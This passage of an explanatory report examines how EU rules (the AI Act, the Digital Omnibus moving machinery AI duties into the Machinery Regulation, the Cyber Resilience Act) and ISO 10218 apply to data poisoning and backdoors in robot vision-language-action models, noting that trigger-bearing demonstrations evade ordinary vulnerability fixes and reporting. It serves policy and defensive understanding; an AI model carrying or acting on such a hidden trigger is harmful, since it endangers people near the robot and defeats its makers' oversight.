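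The EU's AI Act is more explicit, and its Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have measures against data poisoning where appropriate. But machinery no longer falls under those requirements directly. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, by KAN, a German body for workplace safety and standards, explains that an amendment published on 24 July 2026 moves the AI requirements for machinery into the Machinery Regulation. The European Commission is to set them out there in a delegated act (a detailed rule it issues under an existing law). *The EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a summary by the law firm Taylor Wessing, gives 2 August 2028 as the expected date.

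The new requirements should still cover training data in some form. According to an official note from Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy (2026), they must reflect the AI Act's main duties, including risk management and data governance. Robot makers may have to screen demonstrations for triggers or only document where they came from, depending on what the Commission writes.

The Cyber Resilience Act applies to products with digital elements, meaning hardware or software and the remote data processing it relies on. The act could therefore cover both a commercial robot and the VLA that its manufacturer runs on its own servers. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. Most other duties, such as secure design and security updates, apply from 11 December 2027. A hobbyist who uploads demonstrations outside of commercial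 activity has none of these duties.

These duties suit ordinary software flaws best. The National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-25874* (2026), from April, described one in LeRobot, which unsafely unpacked data from unauthenticated network connections. A programmer can correct the responsible line of code and send out an update. A backdoored model has no faulty line to correct, and a manufacturer that doesn't know about the backdoor cannot report it. The act's binding requirements do not specify how to screen training data, although one of its explanatory recitals lists data poisoning as a risk for high-risk AI systems.

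ISO 10218 is the international safety standard for industrial robots, so it does not cover household robots. Its 2025 revision added cybersecurity requirements for cases where an attack could affect safety. Compliance is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. The standard mainly covers how manufacturers build robots and integrators install them, including the protective stops and speed limits that would still work if the VLA had a backdoor.
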